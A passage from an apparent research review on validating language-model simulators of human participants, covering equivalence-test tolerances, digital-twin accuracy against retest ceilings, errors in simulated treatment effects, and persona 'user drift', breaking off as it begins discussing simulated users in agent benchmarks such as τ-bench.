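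Suppose the outcome is whether a player still chooses machine A at trial 60, and 20% of people do. The discrepancy is the gap between the human share and the simulated share, and the tolerance is 0.10. Cipresso doesn't give a formula for ε, so the table sets it to 1.645 standard errors of the human share, the usual allowance for a one-sided 95% limit.

| Measured gap | People | ε | Cipresso's rule | Equivalence test |
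|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 50 | 0.093 | 0.12 ≤ 0.193, pass | 0.213 > 0.10, fail |
| 0.12 | 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.12 > 0.109, fail | 0.129 > 0.10, fail |
| 0.06 | 50 | 0.093 | 0.06 ≤ 0.193, pass | 0.153 > 0.10, fail |
| 0.06 | 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.06 ≤ 0.109, pass | 0.069 < 0.10, pass |

Under Cipresso's rule, the simulator with a gap of 0.12 passes with 50 people and fails with 5,000. With ten people, any simulator with a gap of up to 0.31 would pass. The equivalence test has the opposite problem, because it fails a good simulator if the sample is small, but this gives the team a reason to collect more data.

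Cipresso's rule suits a team that only wants to discard clearly bad simulators before a larger study, because it rarely rejects one that is truly within tolerance. Sampling error is also a valid concern, since it can put even a perfect simulator over a small tolerance. A larger sample or an unbiased measure, such as the usual estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, deals with this without loosening the tolerance.

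### Centaur's three-point margin

Binz and colleagues (2025) used an equivalence test when they ran Centaur freely on the horizon task, where people have either one free choice or six. Centaur earned a mean reward of 54.12 (SD 2.89), compared with 52.78 (SD 2.90) for people. The means were equivalent within a margin of ±3 points (two one-sided tests, P = 0.02).

Three points is a generous margin, slightly more than one standard deviation. If people's rewards follow a bell curve, a simulator whose average reward is three points too high outperforms about 85% of people. The measured gap of 1.34 points is nearly half a standard deviation. The P value implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 90% interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 2.7 points, and Centaur would have failed with a margin of 2.5.

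Passing the equivalence test is good evidence that Centaur's average reward on the horizon task is within three points of people's. But a player who explores too much when one choice is left and too little when six are left might earn about as much overall as a typical person. The average reward therefore doesn't show whether Centaur responds to the number of remaining choices, which is the task's main perturbation. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people, but the equivalence test covers only reward, and Namazova and colleagues later found that Centaur's free runs did not reproduce the effect of the remaining choices. The horizon task was also in Centaur's training data, so this was not a test on a held-out perturbation.

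### Human variation as a yardstick

Cipresso says δ reflects measurement noise, the model's approximation error and the natural variability of behaviour. All three make discrepancies larger, but they don't determine how large a discrepancy is acceptable. If δ grew with the model's approximation error, worse models would face a looser standard.

One common approach is to judge closeness by how much people differ from each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses this to test whether a language model can replace one member of a group that labels data. The study compares agreement within the all-human group with agreement after the model replaces one person, and bases the margin on how much agreement normally varies between people. This is easy to justify for labelling, where a project already accepts any competent person who is available.

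The difference between the averages of two random groups of people depends on the size of the groups. With a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 50 differ by 4 points on average, while two groups of 5,000 differ by 0.4. A team that set its tolerance, δ, from this difference would again get an easier test by recruiting fewer people. Comparing random halves of the human sample is still a useful check on chance, but it's a poor way to set δ.

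Samples from different cities or years are better, because differences between them don't vanish as the samples grow. But those differences may be larger than the decision allows. If people in two cities differ by 15 points, a simulator of one city that is off by 15 points is no more accurate than data from the other.

### What a retest ceiling leaves out

Studies of digital twins often compare a simulator's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer the General Social Survey as that person. The model's answers matched the real person's 68.85% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their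 answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, 85%.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to a long series of questionnaires. They tested the twins on a pricing study and 16 classic experiments about judgement, giving partial credit for near misses. The twins scored 71.72%, which is 88% of the 81.72% that people scored when they retook the tests and were compared with their own earlier answers.

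These ratios look high partly because very simple methods already score well. In a later version of Park and colleagues' study, which used Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody scored 59.3%. The last column below shows how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the retest score each method closes. The baseline is the most common answer for Park and colleagues and random guessing for Toubia and colleagues.

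| Method | Accuracy | Ratio to retest | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park: interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Park: interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Park: demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Park: most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Toubia: twins based on GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 71.7% | 88% | 56% |
| Toubia: random guessing | 59.2% | 72% | 0% |

The richest prompts clearly help. Demographics add almost nothing beyond the most common answer, although someone who read only the ratios might think they get a simulator three quarters of the way to matching a person.

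The retest score is also not a true ceiling, because a simulator can exceed it. Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions, independently each time. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A simulator that always says "yes" agrees with them 80% of the time, so its ratio to the retest score is 0.80/0.68, or about 118%, even though it reproduces none of the person's variability.

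A more serious problem is that a simulator's errors may all go in the same direction, whereas people's inconsistencies tend to cancel out. Toubia and colleagues asked people twice whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. The share who refused was 45.1% the first time and 44.8% the second, but only 4% of the twins refused. A health agency that relied on the twins would underestimate refusals by about 41 percentage points, even though the study's headline ratio is 88%.

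The retest also provides little evidence about responses to a change, because Toubia and colleagues put people in the same experimental condition both times. In one experiment on whether people keep spending because they have already paid, the twins showed the reverse of the human effect. In the later version of Park and colleagues' study, even with the richest prompts, the simulated effects in five experiments were larger than the human ones by a median factor of 4.9.

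An accurate simulator can still give a badly wrong estimate. Hullman and colleagues explain that the size of the error in the estimate depends on whether the simulator's errors are related to the variable under study. If a simulator overestimates donations by $2 for one party's supporters and underestimates them by $2 for the other's, its average error may be zero, but its estimate of the gap between the parties is off by $4. In one example they describe, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

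### Later digital twins

Newer studies suggest that twins do much better on some kinds of question than on others. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited participants from Toubia and colleagues' study to take part in 19 new ones. Twins based on GPT-4.1 (2025) had an accuracy only 0.014 higher than the same model with no information about the person. The twins' answers correlated with people's at only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins that knew just demographics. Using other models, including Gemini 3 Pro (2025), didn't raise the correlation above 0.23.

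Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about the error to expect from asking ten people. A team that can afford to survey 50 people from the right population will usually get a better estimate of an average from them than from these twins.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, had more success with data from a long-running German household panel. They built twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Google's Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, at 78.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the best correlation, at 0.59. The correlation was probably higher partly because the held-out questions came from the same panel as the information in the prompts. Someone's answers about work and income are good predictors of their other answers on those topics, but not necessarily of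 their reaction to something new.

Matching an average effect and matching individuals also require separate tolerances. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reanalysed 12 comparisons from Toubia and colleagues' data. In one, wording a choice in terms of losses instead of gains shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But within each condition, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about who would answer higher or lower than average. The median correlation across the comparisons was 0.028. The strongest was 0.26, in a comparison where the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

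### Beating a simple baseline

A simulator should at least outperform the simplest alternatives, but some don't. Park and colleagues measured choices in economic games on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average for everybody gave a mean error of 0.28, while their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, whichever information the simulations used. People's own retest error was 0.21, so there was room to do better.

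A simulator that beats a baseline may still not be good enough. A forecast with an error of 20 points is better than one with an error of 30, but both may be useless for choosing a price.

A baseline that predicts no change can pass an equivalence test. If extra reminders make people exercise four minutes longer per day and the test tolerates an error of five minutes in that effect, a baseline that predicts no effect from reminders will pass with enough data. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* recommends checking whether such a baseline would pass. If it would, a simulator's pass may still show that its error is too small to matter for a particular decision, but it is not evidence that the simulator responds to reminders as people do.

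### Starting from the decision

The best way to set δ is to work out how large an error would lead to a worse decision. Total variation distance makes this possible even if the team hasn't decided which outcome to use, because a limit on it also limits the error in many averages. Take any outcome Y between 0 and 1, such as the share of plays on machine A. The average of Y equals the area under the curve of P(Y > t) as t goes from 0 to 1, so

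$$\big|E_B[Y] - E_M[Y]\big| = \left|\int_0^1 \big(P_B(Y>t) - P_M(Y>t)\big)\,dt\right| \le \text{TV}(P_B, P_M).$$

The inequality holds because "Y is greater than t" is an event, and the probabilities that two distributions assign to an event never differ by more than the total variation distance between them. If the outcome ranges from 0 to 100 plays, a distance of 0.05 means the average is off by at most five plays.

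Now suppose a company wants to pick the better of two letters that remind customers to renew a contract. Let the true renewal rates be μ₁ and μ₂, with the first higher by g, and let the simulated rates be m₁ and m₂. If each simulated rate is off by less than g/2, then

$$m_1 > \mu_1 - \frac{g}{2} = \mu_2 + \frac{g}{2} > m_2,$$

so the simulator puts the letters in the right order. The company doesn't know g in advance, but the argument also works in reverse. If an equivalence test has shown that each simulated rate is within two points of the human one, the company can trust the order whenever the simulated rates differ by more than four points.

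When the simulated rates are closer than that, the company may pick the wrong letter, but its loss is limited. If every simulated average is within δ of the truth, the option that looks best in the simulation is at most 2δ worse than the true best, however many options there are. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers, a renewal is worth $50 and a trial with real customers would cost $100,000. If δ is one percentage point, choosing by simulation can lose the company at most 2 × 0.01 × 100,000 × $50 = $100,000, the same as the cost of the trial. With a larger δ, skipping the trial could cost more than running it.

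Verifying a small tolerance can require a large sample. If the renewal rates are near 50% and the company wants each simulated rate to be within half a percentage point of the true rate, it needs at least 27,000 people per letter to pass an equivalence test, even with a measured error of zero. With that many people, it could compare the letters directly. Validating a simulator this precisely makes sense only if the company can use the result for many later decisions within the test domain.

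These limits are cautious. Two distributions can have a large total variation distance and the same average, so a team that cares about a single average should test that average directly. The g/2 condition is also stricter than necessary if the errors are similar for both options. A simulator that overestimates renewals by 20 points for both letters still ranks the letters correctly, but would be a bad basis for a revenue forecast.

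### When every perturbation has to pass

Cipresso's criterion applies to the worst perturbation in the test domain, so a simulator has to pass the test for every perturbation. A simulator that is out of tolerance on even one can pass overall only by wrongly passing that test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The team therefore doesn't need a stricter significance level just because it runs many tests.

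The cost is that good simulators often fail. Suppose each test has a power of 90%, meaning that a simulator that is truly within tolerance passes nine times out of ten. With ten independent tests, it passes all of them with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

A team that saw one failure in ten tests might conclude that the simulator was weak on that perturbation, when the failure was due to chance. If the tests share participants or a control group, their results tend to agree, and the probability of passing all ten is usually higher than 35%.

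For a good simulator to pass all ten independent tests 90% of the time, each test needs a power of about 99%. In the slot-machine game, with a standard deviation of 25 points, a tolerance of 5 and a simulator with no error, this raises the number of people needed per perturbation from about 270 to 440. The simulator's true error matters even more, and a simulator only just within tolerance is very hard to approve. If the true error is 3 points instead of zero, a single test with 90% power needs about 1,340 people, because it has to distinguish an error of 3 from one of 5.

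Requiring nine passes out of ten, instead of all ten, would raise a good simulator's chance of passing from 35% to 74%, but its predictions for the tenth perturbation could then be arbitrarily bad. A team could also drop perturbations on which it expects the simulator to do badly, which would shrink the declared test domain. It's better to choose fewer perturbations, all of which matter to the decision, and test each with enough people.

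### Why δ has to come first

The 5% limit on false passes applies only if the team chooses δ without looking at the results. Once the team knows that the interval for Centaur's error extends to about 2.7 points, it can guarantee a pass by choosing 3 or a failure by choosing 2. The team must also choose the outcome and the discrepancy measure before seeing the results, since a simulator that fails on switching times may pass on total reward. The preregistration should therefore fix all three, along with the rules for excluding participants.

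Different users need different tolerances, so a report should also give the confidence interval for every perturbation, including those on which the simulator failed. A casino that can accept an error of ten percentage points may be able to use a simulator that failed with a tolerance of five, provided the casino set its own tolerance before seeing the interval.

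## Do realistic responses mean correct treatment effects?

A simulator can closely match people's responses both with and without an intervention and still get the intervention's effect wrong, including its direction. A treatment effect is the difference in average response between the treated and control groups, so the simulated effect is correct only if the simulator's average error is the same in both groups.

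Let e₁ be the simulated average minus the human average among those who receive the intervention, and e₀ the same difference in the control group. If τ_M is the simulated effect and τ_B the human one, then

$$\tau_M - \tau_B = e_1 - e_0.$$

Suppose an advert raises people's average support for a policy from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale. A simulator that predicts 49 without the advert and 48 with it is within five points of the true average in both cases, but because its errors differ (−1 and −4), it wrongly predicts that the advert reduces support. A simulator that predicts 70 and 72 is 20 points too high in both cases but gets the effect exactly right.

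Passing an equivalence test in each group only loosely limits the error in the simulated treatment effect. If both simulated averages are within δ of the human ones, the effect can still be off by up to 2δ. With a tolerance of five points, that is ten points, or five times the advert's real effect.

Scores for predicting individuals are even less informative, because differences between people are usually much larger than the effect of an intervention. Suppose a model predicts each person's support from their age and politics, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its mean absolute error is then 15.96 points. If the advert raises everyone's support by two points and the model misses this effect entirely, its error in the treated group rises only to 16.04.

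### A test in 62 countries

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measures both kinds of error on the same simulated people. It uses a climate experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to none. One intervention told participants that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and another asked them to write a letter from their future self. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured as the number of trees (up to eight) participants planted through an online task. The paper puts all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

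Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (2025) and Claude 3 Haiku (2024). Each prompt described a real participant's age, country, education, household appliances and politics, and included the text of the intervention if that person had received one. For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regression models to the same personal details.

In the table, response error is the average distance between a person's real and predicted answers. Effect error is the average distance between the human and predicted treatment effects for each country and intervention.

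| Outcome | Response error, regressions | Response error, language models | Effect error, regressions | Effect error, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3–15.4 | 16.0–18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9–14.1 | 15.2–17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Action | 39.7–41.5 | 40.7–43.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |
| Average | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |

Compared with the regressions, the language models had only 7% larger errors in predicting responses, but about twice the error in predicting treatment effects. The exceptions were Gemini, which predicted effects on policy support nearly as accurately as the regressions did, and Claude, which did the same for effects on action.

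How bad this is for the language models depends on how Li and Ji fitted the regressions, which their paper describes in two ways. The methods section describes a separate regression for each condition. Those regressions could estimate each intervention's average effect from people who had received it, which the language models could not do. The supplement describes regressions fitted to all conditions together. If these did not include the intervention as a predictor, they would predict almost no effect from any intervention, in which case the language models did worse than a forecast of no change.

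Some of the error in the predicted effects comes from sampling noise in the human data. An average country had about 80 people per condition. If their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured human effect has a standard error of about 3 points, and even a simulator that predicted the true effect exactly would miss the measured one by 2.5 points on average. The regressions' errors of 3 points for belief and policy support are therefore close to the best possible.

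The countries where the simulated answers were most realistic weren't reliably those where the simulated treatment effects were most accurate. The rank correlation between response error and effect error across countries was 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For GPT-4o-mini, the ten countries with the smallest response errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors had three in common (Chile, China and Portugal), while two random lists of ten would share one or two. Noise in the measured human effects weakens the correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

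### Choosing a prompt by its response error

Teams often try several prompts and keep the one whose answers best match people's. For a new intervention, they can only make this comparison with people who haven't received it. Li and Ji recreated this situation by testing five ways of improving their prompt on 5,093 people from the control group.

Adding the real answers of six similar people to the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting, gave the smallest response error. In the full experiment, it again gave all three models their smallest response errors, but the effect error rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, the effect error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. It rose even though the six people were in the same experimental condition as the person being simulated, so prompts for treated participants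 included real answers from others who had received the same intervention. A team testing a new intervention wouldn't have such answers.

Another prompt asked the model to work out the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. But its response error in the control group was 23.76, barely below the original prompt's 23.81, so a team choosing the prompt with the smallest response error would have rejected it.

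Response error is a poor basis for choosing a prompting method because the method barely affects it. The method explained less than 1% of the variation in response error, and differences between outcomes explained most of it. The method and its interaction with the outcome explained between 21% and 65% of the variation in effect error.

Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries.

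| Prompt | 12 countries: response error | 12 countries: effect error | 27 countries: response error | 27 countries: effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.07 | 26.52 | 10.74 | 3.20 |
| Six real answers | 21.09 | 19.28 | 10.73 | 3.22 |
| Reasoning about values | 29.70 | 4.31 | 11.51 | 2.91 |

In the 12-country experiment, few-shot prompting reduced both response error and effect error, so more realistic answers don't always come with less accurate effect estimates. In the 27-country experiment, it made almost no difference to either error. However, in both experiments the prompt with the largest response error had the smallest effect error. Together, the three datasets support the claim that response error is a poor guide to effect error, but not the stronger claim that reducing one tends to increase the other.

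Li and Ji tested only small models, all much less capable than those of late 2026, and only on climate interventions. But the same gap has appeared elsewhere. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, cite the digital twins that Toubia and colleagues built with GPT-4.1-mini. The twins scored highly on individual answers but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects in 11 behavioural economics experiments.

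### Reversing the message

If a simulator responds to an intervention's content, weakening or reversing the argument should change the predicted effect. Li and Ji tested this by having GPT-5.4 (2026) rewrite three of the interventions and giving the rewrites to GPT-4o-mini. For the statement about scientific consensus, one version only paraphrased the original. Another made it neutral by replacing the consensus with a statement that scientists were still studying the causes of warming. A third reversed it by attributing warming to natural cycles.

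For attitudes, the simulated effects mostly moved in the expected direction. Reversing the consensus statement reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. For action, the error changed by −0.4 points with the paraphrase, +3.5 with the text that had lost its persuasive force and −1.3 with the opposite argument. These changes have no sensible order. No human participants read the new versions, so the results can't show whether their predicted effects were correct.

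A possible explanation is that the models derive actions from attitudes. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and the number of trees planted correlated at only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39, even though Li and Ji asked about belief and action in separate prompts. A model that links planting trees to belief this closely will predict more trees whenever a message changes beliefs.

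This can't be the whole explanation. The prompt that asked for reasoning about values raised the correlation to 0.75, yet it gave the most accurate effects overall. When Li and Ji told the model to infer attitudes and behaviour separately, the error for action grew by 2 to 3 points in all three interventions. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error for the consensus statement but raised it by 8 points for the letter from the future self.

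Sensitivity to wording is a problem for fine-tuned simulators too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when small changes in wording greatly changed an item's meaning, human and simulated responses differed notably, even with Centaur. This matters for perturbation tests because many interventions change only a few words.

### Right order, wrong size

Some direct comparisons of simulated and human treatment effects have been much more encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The researchers had GPT-4 (2023) simulate the participants and compared its answers between conditions. The simulated effects had a correlation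 of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was also high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the match. In a second collection of 15 very large experiments, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of experts.

A high correlation doesn't show that the effects were the right size. If every simulated effect is twice the human one, the correlation is still 1. GPT-4's errors were roughly of this kind. In a commentary on the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size.

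A simulator that ranks two appeals correctly is enough for choosing the better one. But a researcher who uses the simulated effect to plan an experiment could end up with a study too small to detect the real effect, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 25 points, the true effect is 2 points and the simulator predicts 4. To have an 80% probability of detecting a 4-point effect, the researcher recruits about 610 people per group. With that sample, the probability of detecting the real effect is 29%.

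The results for GPT-4 don't contradict Li and Ji. A simulator can correctly rank one intervention as more persuasive than another and still get the size of both effects wrong. The 70 experiments also covered many topics, and a high correlation is easier to reach if some effects are large and others are close to zero. Li and Ji asked whether realistic answers are evidence of accurate effects, and they recommend comparing effects directly, as in the 70 experiments.

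Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran a still larger comparison, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and DeepSeek V3 (2024) to simulate 156 experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The models did worse on studies of race, gender and ethics. According to Hullman and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was about 0.5, much lower than in the 70 survey experiments.

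When people had shown no significant effect in an experiment, the simulation still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Significant simulated effects were therefore almost as common in these experiments as in those where people had shown an effect. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the count of reproduced effects presumably excludes significant effects in the wrong direction. Still, a significant simulated effect is weak evidence that people will show one too.

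Part of the reason is that simulated answers vary less than human ones. Suppose an intervention raises the average answer by one point among both people and simulated participants, with 200 in each treatment and control group. If the human answers have a standard deviation of 25, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 and is far from significant. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 0.5 and the same difference is significant. Some of the human null results may also reflect small real effects that the original studies missed.

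Low variability inflates standardised effect sizes as well. Cui and colleagues converted each effect to a correlation r and then to

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r},$$

which is known as Fisher's z. The simulated values were two to three times the human ones. But a correlation grows when the spread within groups shrinks, even if the difference between the averages stays the same. A simulator could therefore have twice the human z and still predict the right number of points. Researchers should compare the raw difference and the spread separately to see which one is wrong.

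Newer models can still exaggerate effects, as Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) did in Park and colleagues' simulations. Subgroup comparisons may have a similar problem, since Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. This finding is about survey answers, not treatment effects, but if the same bias affects how groups respond to a message, a campaign could target the wrong people.

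### A price that changes the shop

Simulated effects can also be wrong because the intervention also changes things that should stay fixed. Gui and Toubia demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o-mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the regular price. They also surveyed 991 Americans, who saw randomly chosen prices for the same products. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at medium prices, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

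To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details the prompt left open. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, higher prices for competing products and a later expiry date. A very low price therefore came with cheap competitors and a product close to expiring, which may be why the simulated customers were less interested in it.

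These associations are reasonable in ordinary shops, where a low price often means that a product is about to expire. But an experiment sets the price at random, and a random discount carries no information about the expiry date. In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase Y when somebody sets the price to D. The prompt can equally well mean P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D. If the two probabilities differ, no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt.

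Describing the situation in more detail can reduce some errors but introduce others. Adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curve without fully correcting it. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the competitor's price for Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought it whenever it cost no more than the competitor's price and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check what a competitor charges. In another test, as they expanded the description of each customer from 14 characteristics to 30, the error fell and then rose, possibly because the model gave too much weight to characteristics that hardly matter in a supermarket.

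Gui and Toubia's solution was to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and the range it came from. This reduced the error in every model they tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1 (2025), by 1% to more than 60%. With GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both figures are poor, since predicting 0.5 for every product and price can't give an error above 0.5. Fine-tuning helped far more. On product categories missing from the training data, it reduced the error to 0.134 without information about the experiment and to 0.113 with it.

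But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer ("You, AI, are a customer") to an expert who predicts what a customer will do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking for a forecast instead of a role-play. Testing a prompt that describes the random prices but still asks the model to play the customer would separate the two explanations.

### Whom is the model playing?

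Changing the treatment described in a prompt can also change the person the language model simulates. Lin, Yun and colleagues call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention* (May 2026). In their example, two AI health coaches are tested on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language about exercise, and the other speaks in general terms. The model may answer the first as a serious athlete would and the second as someone less active would, because those replies plausibly continue each conversation. The test would then compare answers from two kinds of people, even though the prompt described the same man both times.

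This can't happen in a randomised experiment, because a real person's athletic history is settled before the experiment starts. A language model has no such fixed history to draw on, so it receives the description and the conversation together and produces an answer that fits both. Its training text also contains many cases in which people chose what they were exposed to, so in that text technical talk about exercise is a sign of an athlete.

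To write this down, let A be the coach, Y the user's satisfaction, L the characteristics stated in the prompt and X all the characteristics of the user, including those left unstated. In a randomised experiment, the average satisfaction with coach a is

$$E[Y(a) \mid L] = \int E[Y \mid A = a, X, L]\; P(X \mid L)\, dX.$$

In the simulation, it is

$$E[Y \mid A = a, L] = \int E[Y \mid A = a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A = a, L)\, dX.$$

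Only the last factor differs. P(X | L) describes the same mix of people for both coaches, while the mix in P(X | A = a, L) can change with the coach.

Suppose athletes report a satisfaction of 0.8 and everyone else 0.4, whichever coach they talk to. The true effect of changing the coach is then zero. If the technical coach's style makes the simulated user an athlete 80% of the time, and the general coach's style 30% of the time, the simulated averages are

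$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

The technical coach appears better by 0.20. This difference comes entirely from the change in the share of athletes (0.5) multiplied by the difference in satisfaction between athletes and others (0.4).

Drift can also hide a real effect. If the general coach raises everybody's satisfaction by 0.20, its simulated average becomes 0.72 and the two coaches look equally good. Each conversation in these simulations might be realistic, because athletes and non-athletes both exist. A test of realism would therefore not detect the problem.

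### Asking about traits that cannot change

Lin and colleagues check for drift by asking simulated users about characteristics that the intervention can't affect, such as their race. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. The answers should have the same distribution in both conditions, so the check measures the total variation distance between the two. In the coaching example, 80% of simulated users in one condition and 30% in the other would say they are athletes, a distance of 0.5. The researchers ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the satisfaction rating.

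Lin and colleagues applied the check to six models, including Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Gemini 3 Flash. In one experiment, simulated survey respondents read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then rated the importance of reducing illegal immigration. In two others, simulated users talked to an AI agent that recommended a book or a film in a positive or negative way. The prompts specified only age and sex. Most models showed substantial drift, although its size varied widely between models in the book and film conversations.

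The check works only if the chosen trait is closely related to the drift. Suppose 60% of athletes and 50% of other people live in a city. When asked where they live, 58% of the simulated users in one group and 53% in the other would say a city. The distance is only 0.05, even though the drift accounts for the entire apparent effect. In the book experiment, answers to demographic questions differed little between the groups for some models.

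More sensitive questions have the opposite weakness, because the intervention might really change the answers. One control question in the survey experiment was how much priority the government should give to terrorism. A statement about national security could easily change a real person's answer, and the check would count that change as drift.

Chance also produces a distance above zero, as Lin and colleagues point out. They ran 30 trials per simulated user in each condition. If a user is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, two sets of 30 answers differ by about 0.10 on average, even without any drift. They ran only five trials per user for Gemini 3 Flash, which raises the figure to about 0.25.

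### Fixing more of the persona

Lin and colleagues fix this by describing each simulated user in more detail. They first let the drift happen and ask the simulated users about further characteristics in both conditions. For each user, they pick one of the answers at random, with equal weight on the two conditions, add it to the description and run both conditions again. In the coaching example, 55% of users would be described as athletes, the average of 80% and 30%. Each user is now the same person with both coaches, so average satisfaction is 0.62 with either one and the false effect disappears.

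Lin and colleagues added two characteristics at a time, beginning with demographics and ending with questions about the topic itself, such as how the person views the role of government. In the survey, drift was lower by the end, but adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased it for several models, including Gemma 3 4B (2025) and Qwen3-30B (2025). Religion and the questions about the topic reduced it. Many studies describe simulated participants only by demographics, so this increase in drift may affect their results.

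The repair often worked in the conversations about books and films. It worked in both for Gemma 4, for example, but did little for GPT-OSS-20B (2025). The simulated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then levelled off. This suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, because if both conditions already contain the same kinds of people, adding details about a user shouldn't change the average effect much.

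Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models may drift more, because they are better at inferring what kind of person would be in a given conversation. In the film experiment, the two weakest models showed very little drift. But one of them, Gemma 3 4B, had by far the largest drift in the survey, so the evidence is mixed.

None of these experiments compared the repaired effects with effects in people. A smaller drift and a stable estimate are encouraging, but the estimate can settle on a wrong value. For instance, the added characteristics might dominate the prompt so much that the simulated user responds less to any intervention. The simulated user may also give a detail more attention than a real person would, as with the competitor's price for Coca-Cola.

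The repair makes the two conditions comparable, but it doesn't make the simulated users representative of real ones. If only 20% of the coach's real users are athletes, their average satisfaction is 0.48, not 0.62. The estimated treatment effect will also be wrong if athletes and others respond differently. For example, if the technical coach raises athletes' satisfaction by 0.10 and makes no difference to anyone else, the effect among real users is 0.02, but the repaired simulation, with 55% athletes, gives 0.055. A team that knows the real share of athletes can correct this by weighting the simulated users, but it would have to know that athletic background is the characteristic that matters.

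## Can simulated users replace people in evaluating AI agents?

Simulated users can't yet replace people for measuring how often an agent succeeds or for deciding which of two similar agents is better. They are still useful for finding an agent's faults and for comparing many agents cheaply, provided people repeat some of the tests.

### How a simulated user works

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks from 2024, a language model simulates the customer. Its instructions contain the customer's goal, such as returning an air purifier, their details, and any limits on what they will accept. The agent, a second language model, can look up and change orders in a database and has to follow the shop's rules. The two exchange messages, and the simulator rereads the dialogue before each reply. When the simulator ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database is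 in the correct final state.

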